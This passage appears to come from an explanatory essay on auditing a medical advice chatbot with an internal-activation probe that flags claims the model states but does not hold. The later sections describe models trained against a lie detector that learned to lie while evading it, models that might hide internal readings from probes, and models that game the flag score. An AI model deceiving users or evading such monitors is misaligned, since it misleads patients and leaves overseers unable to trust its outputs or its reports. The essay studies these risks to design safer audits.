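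The error rates must apply to the same unit as the flags. *Catching One in Five* had sensitivity estimates for whole patterns of failure but flag rates for single conversation turns, so it treats its corrected figures as rough illustrations. An audit that counts flags per premise needs sensitivity per premise, not per answer.

People who follow up the flags shouldn't see the probe readings until they have reached a judgment. In the recommender study, the labelling form showed annotators the automatic grader's verdict, which could have biased their labels towards it, a risk acknowledged in the study. The same bias here would make the probe look more accurate than it is.

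The report should also describe how the model behaves when it isn't giving advice. For each flagged claim that gets a follow-up, it could list the probability the model states in a separate conversation and the bets it accepts. Smolin and Wilder found that, for the most capable models, a rule fitted to two domains could accurately predict decisions in a third. This suggests an auditor may not need a large new set of medical questions to interpret such bets. However, the domains they tested didn't include settled medical facts or moral advice.

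Abstentions need their own line because the flag rate depends on how the auditor counts them. If the 180 premises without a settled view count as unflagged, the chatbot appears more consistent than the evidence shows. If the auditor removes them from the total, the flag rate rises from 14% to 17% without any change in the model, and the error rates must then come from calibration cases that also exclude abstentions.

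### Training a model against the score

A developer who finds many conflicts might reward the model for getting fewer flags. This is risky because a score can stop being a reliable measure once a model is trained to improve it, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

For the parent's question, the good outcome is that the chatbot stops telling people that antibiotics will cure a cold. But the flag could also disappear because training changes the model's activations so that the probe classifies the claim as true, while the model still rejects it elsewhere. It could also disappear because the model learns to give the same approval with no checkable reason ("You know your child best"), or because it comes to believe that antibiotics help with colds. In that last case, the conflict would become an honest error, which this audit doesn't flag, and the chatbot would give more people the wrong medical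 information.

Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested a related form of training in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They built about 65,000 examples in which a model could answer a user truthfully or contradict facts in its instructions. In one example, an app had recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asked whether anything unusual had happened. The model earned 1 point for a truthful answer and 2 for a lie that a probe missed, and it lost 1 for a lie that the probe caught.

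With these rewards, a model that lied indiscriminately would average $2 - 3s$ points, where $s$ is the detector's sensitivity. Telling the truth would therefore score higher once the detector caught more than a third of lies. But a model can do better by finding the kinds of lie the detector misses. When the model was trained on replies it generated itself, some versions ended up lying over 85% of the time while evading the detector. The detector read the original model's activations, so the trained model must have evaded it through the content or wording of its replies.

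Other versions became honest. A more sensitive detector and a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model both helped. Training on fixed pairs of replies, which gave the model less chance to explore, kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. Training with a detector can therefore lead to either outcome, but the evidence comes mainly from an 8-billion-parameter model and lies that directly contradicted the prompt, so it doesn't show which settings would be safe for moral advice.

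Researchers disagree about whether to use internal readings in training. *Features as Rewards* (2026) already uses probes to supervise how a model handles invented details. The blog post *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues that developers routinely train on imperfect measures of behaviour, and that internal measures may not be fundamentally different. It argues that repeatedly retraining the probe during training is more dangerous, because this could push the model towards representations that no probe can read. If the probe stays fixed, researchers might be able to train a new one afterwards, though the post says nobody knows how reliably this works. A commenter replies that if training on internals makes the bad readings disappear, the model may only have learned to hide them, and the developer has no independent detector left to check.

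For this audit, the case for keeping the probe out of training seems stronger, because a developer can correct the advice in other ways. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that flattery shows up in behaviour and that ordinary training can probably reduce it. The developer could reward answers that give accurate medical information whether or not the parent hopes for approval, then repeat the audit with a probe and topics not used in training. Even choosing the least-flagged of 20 model versions optimises for the score to some extent, so the final test should use a probe that didn't influence the choice. The test should also check the model's medical accuracy and count the factual premises in each answer, because a fall in either could explain why the flags disappeared.
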